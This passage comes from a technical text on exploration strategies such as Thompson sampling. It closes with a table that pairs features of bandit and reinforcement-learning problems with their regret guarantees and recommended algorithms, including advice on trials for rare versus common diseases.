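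On balance, Thompson sampling or a milder version of it makes sense for rare and serious diseases, especially when there are several treatments and results come quickly. For a common disease with two treatments and slow results, equal groups are usually better.

### Which rule to use

The table matches the main features of a problem with the relevant guarantee and a suitable rule. When several features apply, the designer should deal first with any mistake the learner cannot undo, because the regret bounds for tasks without resets require recoverability.

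| Feature of the problem | Relevant guarantee | Advised choice |
|---|---|---|
| Many cheap decisions among unrelated arms | Lai–Robbins rate in the long run; worst-case regret of order √(NT log T) | Thompson sampling |
| Related actions and a reliable prior | Bayesian regret of at most √(Γ · H(a⋆) · T) | Thompson sampling |
| Many features, a doubtful prior and an option that teaches nothing | Worst-case bounds for modified rules only | Optimism, the feel-good bonus or wider draws |
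| Distant rewards, with a reset after each episode | Bayesian regret of order √(SAH³K), up to logarithms, with exact draws | PSRL, with one draw per episode |
| Mistakes that the learner cannot undo | No sublinear regret in general | Exclude dangerous actions, or learn in a simulator |
| Widely varying contexts | Greedy choice can learn without extra exploration | Greedy choice, with a check that it tries every action |
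| Too many actions for the time available | Entropy bound too large to be useful | Satisficing |
| An informative action that is never best | Information ratio no larger than that of Thompson sampling | Information-directed sampling, or take that action first |
| One final choice after a test | Fastest possible long-run rate of identifying the best arm | Top-two sampling |
| Changing conditions that the learner can record | Bound that does not depend on their order | Deconfounded Thompson sampling, or constant shares |
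| Unannounced changes in the arms | Bounds for fixed arms do not apply | Forget old data and explore less |
| A two-treatment trial for a common disease | Regret bounds say nothing about statistical power | Equal groups |
| A deep network of ordinary width | No regret bound | Ensemble with prior functions, tested against a greedy rule |
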